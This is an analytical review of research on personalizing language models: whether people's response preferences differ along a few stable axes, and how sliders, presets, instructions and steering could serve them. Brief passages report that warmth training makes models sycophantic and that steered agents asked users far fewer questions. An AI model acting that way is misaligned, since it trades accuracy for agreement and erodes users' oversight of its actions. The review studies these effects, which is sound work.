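Zhang and colleagues designed their survey of 15,000 people around two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Both correlate with common political divides, so they roughly indicate political lean.

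YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each of Community Alignment's five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose one of four responses: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and a Llama model's default response. On the first dimension, a secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person's position was their average score over the relevant prompts, excluding those where they picked the default response.

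In every country, the positions formed a single hump near "balanced", with a substantial share of people in each quadrant. The single hump is evidence against two opposed camps, but people who chose at random would produce a hump in the same place. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each participant saw about seven for each, and perhaps five remained after excluding default choices. The average of five random choices has a standard deviation of 0.18, so two thirds of people with no leaning would score between about 0.3 and 0.7, and they would be spread over all four quadrants. An analyst could separate values from chance by checking whether the people who chose traditional responses on half of the prompts also did so on the other half.

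The survey also can't show that these are the main axes of disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues picked the dimensions first and then selected responses that differed along them. The same method could have found differing preferences on formality or humour.

Their stronger finding is about what ordinary datasets leave out. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants' positions fell in the region those answers covered. Some of the other 59% may have fallen outside it by chance, but this doesn't affect the finding that the models' answers were so similar.

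Zhang and colleagues then tested whether PRISM could reveal a preference for these values if raters had one. They replaced the participants' votes with votes from GPT-4o, which they instructed to choose whichever response came closer to a given value, such as tradition. The data then contained a strong and consistent preference, but models fine-tuned on it barely changed. GPT-4o judged them closer to the chosen value than the original model only about half the time, which is roughly chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses that a model had written to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons.

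PRISM therefore provides little evidence about value axes. Community Alignment should provide more, because the same method of writing responses raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. But Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit from individual deviations on Community Alignment either. Either raters differ less on values than the survey suggests, or the reward model's representation of the text doesn't capture the difference. The second explanation is plausible, since that model's directions for safety and values were almost identical.

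The open answers show political disagreement indirectly. Almost everyone who mentioned models trying to influence their users opposed it, and many asked for neutral or unbiased answers. When they named a bias, some objected to a Western or "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. A response that seems neutral to one of these people might seem slanted to another.

Researchers could test for political lean directly by having supporters of rival parties judge the same responses, then checking whether a person's choices on one political issue predicted their choices on others. If supporters preferred their own side's position on only a few topics, such as abortion or gun control, political lean would still be an axis, but it would matter only for responses on those topics.

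### The 21 preference categories

Another way to look for axes is to have a language model explain people's choices. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* applies this method to 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, all single exchanges in English with a clear winner. For each comparison, GPT-4o received both responses and the user's choice, then listed likely reasons for it, such as "conciseness". This produced 4,469 different labels. GPT-4o then merged similar labels into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons.

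According to the method section, these 21 categories contain more than 89% of the 4,469 labels. The abstract describes this as capturing more than 89% of preference variation across individuals, but the figure doesn't measure the share of people or comparisons that the categories cover. The number of labels in a category is also a poor guide to how much that category matters.

| Category | Labels it contains | Comparisons it applies to |
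|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 474 | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 414 | 39% |
| Accuracy | 248 | 29% |
| Engagement | 237 | 11% |
| Conciseness | 28 | 15% |

Conciseness applies to more comparisons than engagement but has about an eighth as many labels, because GPT-4o generated more distinct descriptions of engaging answers than of short ones. Dropping conciseness would lower the coverage figure by less than one percentage point, even though it helps explain nearly one choice in six.

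More importantly, the method never uses information about who voted. GPT-4o could produce much the same list even if every user wanted clear, thorough and accurate answers. Thoroughness and conciseness look like two ends of a length axis, but the same users might have chosen thorough answers to some questions and concise answers to others. GPT-4o also supplied a reason for every vote, including any cast by mistake.

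The researchers checked the labels with 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each saw 20 comparisons, learned which response someone else had preferred and picked the likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the participants explained strangers' votes from the same texts that GPT-4o had read, so their agreement shows that the reasons are plausible but doesn't show that those reasons influenced the original voters.

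The categories could still become candidates for axes if an analyst linked them to individual voters' choices. The analyst would label both responses in each pair without knowing which one won, then estimate how much weight each voter gave to each category. A category would count as an axis only if its weight differed between people in a stable way. The labels should come from more than one language model, because directions for the same concept can differ depending on which model wrote the examples.

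### Five factors that describe models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) identifies five factors that describe differences between language models, not between the people who judge them. The factors are responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The last two sound like rater axes for caution and length.

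Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and had each of 25 models answer every item 30 times. The factor analysis used 240 items that the models answered on a five-point scale. Its table has a row for each model and a column for each item, so a verbosity factor means that models which report adding long preambles also tend to report adding disclaimers. Finding axes among raters would require a table with a row for each person and that person's choices in the cells.

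Contreras had 151 people rate how strongly a response showed each quality, not whether they liked it, and then averaged their ratings for each model, which removes the differences between raters. The models could differ in verbosity even if every rater disliked verbosity equally.

The factors don't reliably predict how the models behave. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their responses. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although people and language model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious (0.63). Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

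The choice of five factors was also partly a judgement. Parallel analysis suggested 19, many of which Contreras considered artefacts of the method, and five was the smallest number Contreras compared. More usefully for the study of raters, people could see consistent differences in how cautious the models were, so comparing responses from different models could help reveal which raters like caution.

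## Does a person want the same things across topics and over time?

A rater has a fixed position on a length axis only if their taste for long answers stays much the same across questions. There are good reasons to doubt that it does. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (June 2026) argues that what people want depends on the task, their expertise, their situation and their state of mind. Most people are experts on some topics, where they want technical depth, and novices on others, where they want connections to familiar ideas. The same person may welcome speculation when exploring an idea but not when making a critical decision.

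If each of a person's tastes varied independently from topic to topic, no short list of numbers could describe that person. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* sorts Chatbot Arena comparisons by 21 topics and by 21 reasons for choosing a response. Describing a rater with a separate weight for each reason on each topic would take 441 weights, even without accounting for haste or mood. The reasons do vary by topic. Humour and engagement hardly ever explain choices about computer science but are common in the arts and humanities.

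### The argument for learning personal preferences

Gârbacea uses this variety to argue against training on pooled preferences, which favours the majority on every trait. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three. The paper also cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once, though Gârbacea acknowledges that the formal conditions don't transfer directly to reward models. Gârbacea instead proposes a model that adapts to the immediate context, the user's goals in a session and their long-term characteristics, within safety limits that apply to everyone.

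The paper calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. But that requires good estimates of what each person wants. When Reward Basis Decomposition adapted to new raters from five or ten pairs, it predicted their choices slightly worse than the shared preference did. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but that benchmark has tasks such as predicting a user's product ratings, so the gains don't show how much personal information helps predict choices between responses.

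A pooled model can already adjust to the context in a prompt, which weakens the argument for using individual models because preferences change with context. Individual models become useful when people react differently to the same context.

### Short answers about facts, long ones about health

Suppose a rater has a length weight of −1 for factual questions and +1 for health questions. Given two equally good answers that differ in length by one unit, they pick the longer one 27% of the time for factual questions and 73% of the time for health questions. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, they pick the longer answer half the time overall. In a model with a single length weight, the estimated weight is therefore zero, as if the rater didn't care about length, even though they prefer shorter answers to factual questions and longer answers to health questions.

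The estimate also depends on what the rater happened to ask about.

| Share of factual questions | Single length weight | Accuracy with one weight | Accuracy with a weight per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.47 | 62% | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 75% | −0.47 | 62% | 73% |

If the rater asked mostly about health one year and mostly about facts the next, their taste for length would seem to have reversed.

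How many axes this adds depends on the other raters. If everyone wants short facts and long health advice, the pattern is part of their shared preference and adds no axes. If half the raters have this pattern and half have the opposite one, they differ along a single axis, with "long on health, short on facts" at one end. If all four combinations of long and short are equally common, describing them takes two axes. With ten topics and independent tastes on each, length alone would require ten axes.

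### Separating the person from the topic and the day

To find out which of these cases is closest to the truth, we can split rater u's reward for a response on topic t and occasion o into four parts:

rᵤₜₒ(y) = s(y) + pᵤ(y) + qᵤₜ(y) + eᵤₜₒ(y).

The shared part s can depend on the prompt, so it includes any effect of topic that is the same for everyone. The stable personal part pᵤ is the same for a rater across all topics and occasions. The part qᵤₜ is the rater's own reaction to a topic, and the residual eᵤₜₒ changes from one occasion to the next. If the shared length weight is zero, the rater above has no stable personal taste for length, and their whole length preference is in qᵤₜ, which is −1 for facts and +1 for health.

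To separate the parts, we need to observe the same people repeatedly. Suppose that 20% of the variation between raters' length weights comes from p, 50% from q and 30% from e, and that we can measure the weights exactly. If we measure each rater's weight twice, the correlation between the two measurements depends on what changed between them.

| The two measurements | Parts in common | Correlation |
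|---|---|---|
| Different topics, different days | p | 0.2 |
| Same topic, different days | p and q | 0.7 |
| Same topic, same occasion | p, q and e | 1.0 |

The first row gives the stable personal share, and the difference between the first two rows gives the topic share. The ratings must come from different days because someone in a hurry may want shorter answers on every topic that day. Different raters must also judge the same topics. If only doctors asked about medicine, we couldn't tell whether medical questions call for technical answers or doctors like technical answers.

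With real votes, estimation error lowers all three correlations. Estimating a single length weight with a standard error of 0.3 takes nearly 60 votes, so measuring one rater on two topics on each of two days would take about 228, more than three times the median number of votes per rater in Community Alignment. Estimating the variances for a whole population takes fewer votes from each person because the errors average out.

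Regardless of topic, people's answers also vary because they make mistakes or haven't formed an opinion. Kirk and colleagues asked returning PRISM participants both to rate and to rank the same four conversations. Within the same trial, the highest-rated model was also the highest-ranked one only 69% of the time.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Several methods let weights depend on the prompt. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, start from a mixture of K reward functions but replace its fixed shares with the output of a small network called a router:

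P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | x) = Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)).

Here fₖ(x) is the weight of reward function k for prompt x, and the weights add up to one. Suppose one function has a coefficient of +1 on answer length and another has −1. If a router gives the second function 90% of the weight on factual questions and 10% on health questions, the model predicts that the longer answer wins 32% of the time on factual questions and 68% on health questions. With fixed equal weights, it would predict 50% for both.

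This formula has no term for the rater, so two people who write the same prompt get the same prediction. The router therefore learns how topics matter in general, and that effect belongs in s. Lee and colleagues also note that such routing uses the text without inferring anything about individual users.

MiCRo personalizes in a second stage, in which the prompt also states what the user cares about. The method updates the functions' weights for each training example. In the simplest setting, it multiplies each weight by the probability that function gave to the preferred response, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two functions start with equal weights and gave the preferred response probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, these become their new weights. A temperature can make the changes larger or smaller. The router then learns to produce such weights from the text, and needs only about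 50 examples for each criterion.

Shen and colleagues compared MiCRo with a single reward and with a mixture whose weights stay fixed. In one test, they used HelpSteer2's scores for five qualities and treated each quality as a separate source of preferences. For example, the response with the higher verbosity score counted as the one chosen for verbosity.

| HelpSteer2 criterion | Single reward | Fixed weights | MiCRo |
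|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 78.4% | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| Correctness | 66.9% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Coherence | 69.1% | 67.9% | 75.4% |
| Complexity | 79.1% | 83.7% | 76.3% |
| Verbosity | 88.2% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Average | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |

The average gain over fixed weights was 2.3 points, with large gains on three criteria and losses of 5 to 7 points on the other two. On RPR, a dataset in which every pair comes with a written criterion, the gain was 3.8 points.

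These gains show that a model predicts better when it can use a statement of what matters, but the "users" are scoring criteria and no person appears twice, so the gains aren't evidence that anyone's tastes change with the topic. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests rely on explicit criteria and partly synthetic settings, and that real users often leave their intentions unstated. To measure q, a researcher would have to give the router each rater's identity and check whether the rater's own topic weights predicted their choices better than the average weights did.

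### Conflict on a low-dimensional surface

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in April, takes inconsistency within a person as its starting point. Someone who is cautious in one situation may take risks in another. Even so, the paper assumes that each person's preferences lie on a low-dimensional surface:

p(z) = BUz.

The columns of B are numerical descriptions of K preferences, such as "risk-taking" and "risk-averse". The short list of numbers z gives the person's current state, and U converts it into a mixture of the K preferences. A person can have conflicting preferences because z can change. For example, someone who is cautious about savings and bold about travel could be at opposite ends of the same line in the two cases, and one coordinate is enough to describe both. As written, neither B nor U depends on the user, so the formula gives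 everyone the same surface of possible preferences.

The assumption matters for the paper's theory. The theory bounds a model's error across the whole surface by its error at a set of training preferences, plus a penalty for the gaps between them. Halving the gaps takes about four times as many training preferences on a two-dimensional surface, but about 1,000 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. Wang and colleagues don't estimate the number of dimensions or compare the surface with a less restrictive model.

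The study tests whether one language model can follow opposite preferences. GPT-4o wrote 4,652 everyday dilemmas, each with options that suit one side or the other of a pair such as competitive and collaborative. The method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning, trains the model on both sides of each pair at once. In the main tests, the model is told which side to favour.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 52% without training, 79% after ordinary fine-tuning on one side, 87% after ordinary fine-tuning on both sides, and 89% with the new method. Most of the improvement over one-sided training therefore came from including both sides. On a second dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on both sides matched the paper's best result of 96.67%.

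The abstract also reports a 44.76% improvement in matching specific users from limited histories, but in the main results that figure is the smallest model's accuracy on questions that ask for every suitable option, not an improvement. The paper doesn't follow any real person across situations, and its limitations section says that the method doesn't yet address long-term tracking of preferences. It shows that a model can serve someone whose preferences conflict if it has information about which preference applies, but not how many coordinates it takes to describe that person's preferences.

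### The same people on different topics

Very little data can separate a person's stable tastes from their reactions to topics. PRISM and Community Alignment contain many conversations per user, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that each conversation typically covers a single topic. But people often choose their own topics, so two raters may appear to have different tastes only because they asked different questions.

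This problem affects *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which ranked language models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each cast at least 25 votes. The correlation between a user's ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. The paper concludes that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's.

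The correlations could be low for other reasons. Users submitted 59 different prompts each on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical user judged each model about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of the models even for a user with average tastes. The large gap between the results of two methods applied to the same votes also suggests that the estimates are unstable. Users also asked about different topics, so a programmer and a poet with identical tastes could favour different models because one model is better at code and the other at poetry.

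A person's favourite model can change even when their criteria stay the same. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models judge answers to coding problems from the perspective of four invented users, including a beginner. They kept each user's criteria fixed and rewrote the problems to suit that user, which changed the models' answers. For the beginner, the judge's favourite changed too, with one model's win rate over another rising from 3% to 77%. When the problems were reworded without being personalized, the win rate was 6%.

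Weights on features of the text are therefore better evidence than favourite models. The stable taste for length that Chen and colleagues found in PRISM belongs in p, but the part of each person's weights that varies by conversation mixes q with e. Participants had only about two conversations of each type, and the two could be on different subjects, so we can't tell whether someone would weight length the same way if they returned to a topic.

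PRISM-X is better designed to answer this question because each returning participant judged the same four models in four domains, which were PRISM's original three and emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that people's preferences between the models depended on the domain. But this result is about averages, which would stay the same if equal numbers of participants switched in opposite directions on emotional topics. Checking whether each person's ratings of the models in one domain predict their ratings in another would reveal such switches.

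### The same people two years later

PRISM-X is also the main source on change over time. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 instructions for an ideal AI and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. 92% agreed or strongly agreed that they did, even though daily use of language models had risen from 5% to 32% of the group. Just under half edited the text, usually only a little. Only requests for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

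People may find it easy to agree with something they wrote themselves, especially if it asks for broad qualities such as truthfulness. Stated priorities also carry over only slightly into PRISM ratings. The 92% therefore shows that people still endorse their general wishes, but they could have changed their minds about length or tone and still agreed with what they wrote.

The blind test gives indirect evidence about choices. The model with individual codes learned from 2023 ratings scored 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on pooled ratings. This small margin could mean that individual tastes were weak, or that they were strong but had changed since 2023. If people's weights in 2025 had a correlation of 0.5 with their weights in 2023, knowing the old weights perfectly would explain only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

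Repeating the measurements after different intervals would help distinguish drift from day-to-day variation. If a person's weights correlate as well after two years as after a day, the changes are only day-to-day variation. If the correlation falls as the interval grows, the person's tastes are drifting.

Two other studies followed people over time, but neither shows whether the same person's taste in responses stayed the same. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which participants talked to an AI every day for a month. It examined whether they would turn to an AI or a person for support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks but measured preferences between AI styles in a separate study.

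### More contexts without many more axes

Even if people's tastes depend heavily on context, they may still differ along only a few axes. Suppose raters have weights for five features on each of 20 topics, or 100 weights per person. These weights could all follow from two numbers:

wᵤₜ = Mₜzᵤ.

Here zᵤ contains rater u's two numbers, and Mₜ is a matrix that converts them into five weights for topic t. Each topic has its own matrix, which is the same for all raters. For example, one number might measure how much a rater worries about their health. A rater with a high value could prefer long, cautious answers about symptoms, while the same number has no effect on which answers they prefer about history.

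The reward on topic t is then wᵤₜ·φ = zᵤ·(Mₜᵀφ), where φ lists the five features of the response. This is an ordinary reward factorization with K = 2, because the basis functions in such a factorization can depend on the prompt. A person's weights can therefore stay fixed while their tastes change with the topic, provided that people's tastes change in a few common patterns.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) makes a similar assumption about the user's circumstances. Its model lets characteristics such as age and education interact with features such as the complexity of an explanation, and restricts the matrix of interactions to a low rank. Twenty characteristics and 50 features have 1,000 interactions, but 140 numbers are enough to describe them if the matrix has rank 2.

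There is little evidence for such patterns. A survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), says that preferences about tone and reasoning style are often stable across tasks, while interests and opinions vary more with context. The survey classifies preferences this way without measuring them. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports that language models answer questions about a user's preferences better when they see preferences from other domains that reflect the same personality trait. This would be consistent with a few traits shaping many preferences. But the researchers grouped preferences by trait instead of following individuals, and showing the models preferences from a mix of traits had already raised accuracy from 46% to 68%.

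*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* suggests that even fewer than 21 categories may describe most of the variation in people's preferences within a single topic. The total across topics could still be large. If raters differed along three axes on each of 21 topics, and each topic's axes were unrelated to the others', there would be 63 axes altogether.

The best test would be to estimate each rater's numbers from their choices on all topics but one, then predict their choices on the topic left out. If these predictions are more accurate than those based on the shared preference, the same few numbers apply across topics. If they are more accurate only on the topics used to estimate the numbers, each topic needs its own numbers.

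PRISM-X comes close to this test, because its individual codes came from three domains and it also tested the models on a fourth, emotional wellbeing. Both trained models kept their advantage over the original model in that new domain. But the individual codes added so little benefit across all four domains that the experiment provides little evidence about whether personal tastes carried over to emotional wellbeing.

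## What can a model with a few controls offer under each answer?

If a person's tastes carry over from one topic to the next, they can set each control once. How much the controls help depends on how the differences between people are spread over the axes. Suppose five axes account for 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the variation between people, and many small axes account for the rest. Five controls, one for each large axis, then cover 80% of the variation, and the first two cover 60%. If people instead differ along 50 axes that account for 2% each, five controls cover only 10%, and covering 80% would take 40 controls.

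When two responses are equally good by the shared preference, a model that captures a share c of the variation picks the one a rater prefers with probability 1 − arccos(√c)/π. This assumes that each rater's score gaps follow a bell curve and that raters make no mistakes.

| Controls | Variation covered | Preferred response picked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Five, for 50 equal axes | 10% | 60% |
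| Five, for the large axes, set imperfectly | 39% | 72% |
| Five, for the large axes, set perfectly | 80% | 85% |

The third row assumes that the positions people choose correlate at 0.7 with their true tastes, which roughly halves the coverage because 0.7² is 0.49. The gains are also smaller on pairs where one response is clearly better by the shared preference.

### Sliders, presets, written instructions or a default

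If preferences reduce to a few axes, sliders work well. A developer can also infer each user's settings from a short questionnaire, as PReF does with 10 to 20 comparisons. If people are spread evenly along an axis, dividing them into three groups accounts for 89% of the variation, so a switch with "less", "default" and "more" works nearly as well as a slider. Presets are a poor substitute, because covering three positions on each of five axes would take 243 of them.

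Presets work well when people fall into a few types, because one choice sets every trait at once. But people have to choose the right preset. If 75% of people like long answers and 25% like short ones, a default of long answers suits 75%. Offering two equally prominent presets improves on that default only if more than 75% of people pick the one that matches their taste.

If people differ along many axes, written instructions let each person address different ones, which a fixed set of sliders can't do. In the example with 50 equal axes, a person's five most unusual tastes account for a little over 40% of what sets them apart, if tastes follow bell curves. Five sentences about those tastes could capture about four times as much of that difference as five sliders that are the same for everyone. This assumes that people know which of their tastes are unusual and can describe them, and that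 the model follows the instructions. Saved memories and examples of answers a person liked could help with tastes that are hard to put into words.

If there is little recoverable difference between people, the best offer is a good default that users can easily correct. A slider can make things worse if users' errors in setting it are larger than the distance between their tastes and a default set at the average. In PRISM, the weights that raters put on length had a standard deviation of 0.17, so people who set a length slider with a typical error of 0.25 would on average do better to keep the default. Asking for a shorter answer after reading a long one takes an extra turn, but users don't have to predict their own taste, and it also suits someone who wants short answers about facts and long ones about health.

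### Named dimensions that people can edit

A system can also infer a person's tastes from their choices and then let the person correct what it inferred. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes one such method. For many pairs of options, a language model lists reasons for choosing either one. It condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and judges which options score higher on each. Each option is represented by 4,096 numbers, and for each dimension a regression finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the model's judgments. To learn a person's preferences, the method estimates one weight per named dimension and ignores everything else in the 4,096 numbers.

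After each choice, the program can show the person what it would infer, for example "You aren't into action intensity". Some participants could keep or remove each statement. Others could move it to one of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The method then finds the weights θ that minimize

−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ holds the weights implied by the person's edits, μ sets how much those edits count, and λ penalizes large weights. With no choices yet and a small λ, the estimate is almost exactly θ̄. Choices then pull it away if they disagree with the edits.

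Two preregistered experiments tested the method, one with 450 participants judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 choosing films. Each participant made 20 choices, and each experiment used ten named dimensions. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
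| Adding statements that people kept or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding statements that people moved between five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically clear. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage faded as choices accumulated.

Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though, because ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.2% of the variation between options, while the named ones contain about 15%. In a stricter test, the ten main directions from PCA predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, and choices about dilemmas somewhat less well. Naming the dimensions therefore makes the weights readable and editable without reducing accuracy, but most of the gain over random directions may come from using directions along which the options vary more.

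Neither experiment compared individual weights with a single set fitted to everyone, so some of the gain may also come from preferences that almost all participants share, such as favouring honest actions.

In the film experiment, participants who kept or removed statements also clearly preferred the profile built with their edits, even though it predicted their choices no better. A developer who judges a control by user satisfaction could likewise conclude that it helps when it doesn't.

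### Why the result may not carry over to model responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to language model responses and found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, emotional resonance, depth, creativity and formality. These captured 6% of the variation among responses, while the 15 best directions from PCA would capture about 43%.

Like the PCA components of response pairs, this calculation doesn't use votes, so the 6% doesn't measure differences between people. Much of the other 94% could reflect differences in subject matter, because the calculation compares responses drawn at random from the whole collection, which may answer different prompts.

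No participant used these 15 dimensions to choose between responses, and the gains would probably be smaller than for films. The dimensions overlap more. On average, the other 14 predict 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10% to 17% in the other domains, so a person who edits "conciseness" may also need to correct "efficiency" and "depth". Some dimensions have an end that hardly anyone would choose, such as "unclear". People are also used to describing their taste in films. A film is the same for everyone, whereas what someone wants from a response depends on what they asked. In studies of response ratings, individual weights have added little to the shared preference, so people may have less to correct.

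### Building a control

A developer can add a control without changing the model. The model writes several responses, a reward model scores each one as s + w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The term s is the shared preference, and each slider sets one of the weights w.

This method can only choose from what the model wrote. Picking the response that scores highest on a trait raises that trait by an average of about 1.0 standard deviations across responses if the model writes 4 responses, 1.8 if it writes 16 and 2.3 if it writes 64. Each trait rises less when a user turns up several at once. If a user turns up five unrelated traits equally and the model writes 16 responses, each trait rises by only about 0.8 standard deviations (1.8/√5), even if the choice ignores quality.

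To test how much choosing better among responses could help, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a model write 64 responses to each prompt and compared them with text the user had written. Choosing with the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of the improvement possible from always choosing the closest match, and under 12% on eight of nine datasets. A small model trained for the task did better. Two measures of word overlap agreed on the best response in only 12% to 37% of cases, so part of the possible improvement probably comes from responses that score high on one measure by chance. The study didn't ask people which responses they preferred.

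Developers can instead use the weighted reward to train the model. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, this typically requires a separate model for each combination of weights, or 243 models for five controls with three positions each. Developers can avoid this by training one model per reward function and averaging the models' parameters, weighting each model by the user's settings.

Attribute-conditioned training needs only one model. Each training prompt includes the desired settings, such as "length 2 of 5, formality 4 of 5", and training rewards responses that match them. The model learns to follow whatever settings appear in the prompt, but it may be less reliable for combinations that were rare in training.

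Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, while it writes. Researchers average the activations when the model shows a trait and when it doesn't. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction v for the trait, often called a persona vector if the trait is part of the model's character. During use, the program replaces the activations h with h + αv. The slider sets α, and a negative value reduces the trait. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), researchers have extended these directions from personality to behaviours such as sycophancy.

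Steering can make text less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49 with steering and about 88 with ordinary prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but the paper describes it as unsuitable for precise formatting, so it would be a poor way to control lists or headings. A written instruction can also override steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering no longer affected the model's answers to a personality test once the prompt described a character.

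### When one control moves another trait

Controls are hard to use if they interfere with each other. For example, raising a length slider by one unit might also raise caution by 0.6, and raising a caution slider by one unit might also raise length by 0.6. Someone who wants answers one unit longer but no more cautious would have to set length to +1.56 and caution to −0.94. They would have to find these settings by trial and error, and they couldn't get the answers they want at all if the length slider stopped at +1. If the side effect were 0.18 instead of 0.6, the settings would be +1.03 and −0.19, and most people could ignore the interference.

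*PERSONA* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's internal directions for nervousness and carelessness. But when the researchers steered only nervousness, carelessness in the model's answers changed 18% as much as nervousness did. The overlap between two directions can therefore exaggerate how much users would notice one trait changing when they adjust the other.

In other cases, the interference is larger than the intended effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five directions in a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. All five mainly made the model more autonomous. The direction for persistence raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Even with the direction trained on deference, questions to the user fell from 78% to 16% of tool calls. Five sliders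 based on these directions would therefore offer little more than one control.

Researchers disagree about how often directions overlap. The Jungian steering paper cites one study in which nearly independent directions could be added together successfully, and another in which directions for the Big Five personality traits depended on each other. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out another problem. Researchers learn each direction from an unsteered model, so once one slider changes the activations, the direction for the next may no longer match its trait, and the text becomes less coherent.

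Written instructions have side effects too. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that responses written under an instruction to be concise were judged more expert in only 26% of comparisons. Instructions to be detailed, outgoing or expert typically made responses longer in more than 70% of comparisons, so a user who asks for a more outgoing manner may also get longer answers they don't want.

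Training a model for one trait can also affect its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. Someone who turned up warmth on a model with this problem would get kinder but less accurate answers.

Even establishing which trait caused a side effect can be hard. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared training on short, rewritten answers with training on long, original ones, and found that the two versions of the model also differed in other ways. To test whether length was responsible, the researchers trained a third version on long answers cut to the length of the short ones. But the cuts also removed clarifying questions, hedges and lists, and the results were inconclusive.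 Length and caution are partly linked because caveats make an answer longer.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of interference in a commercial product involves ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, a preset based on written instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI also rewarded the model during training for following those instructions well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

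The playful Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The habit also spread to answers for people who had not chosen that style. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present. The company suspects that later training on the model's own answers spread the habit further.

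OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A developer therefore has to check how a new control affects people who leave it off as well as those who use it.

### What ChatGPT users can set

ChatGPT combines presets, switches, written instructions and memory. OpenAI lists a default style and six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When it added three of them in November 2025, OpenAI said the options reflected "how people naturally steer the model", according to The Independent. The company didn't say whether people fell into types or just made certain requests often.

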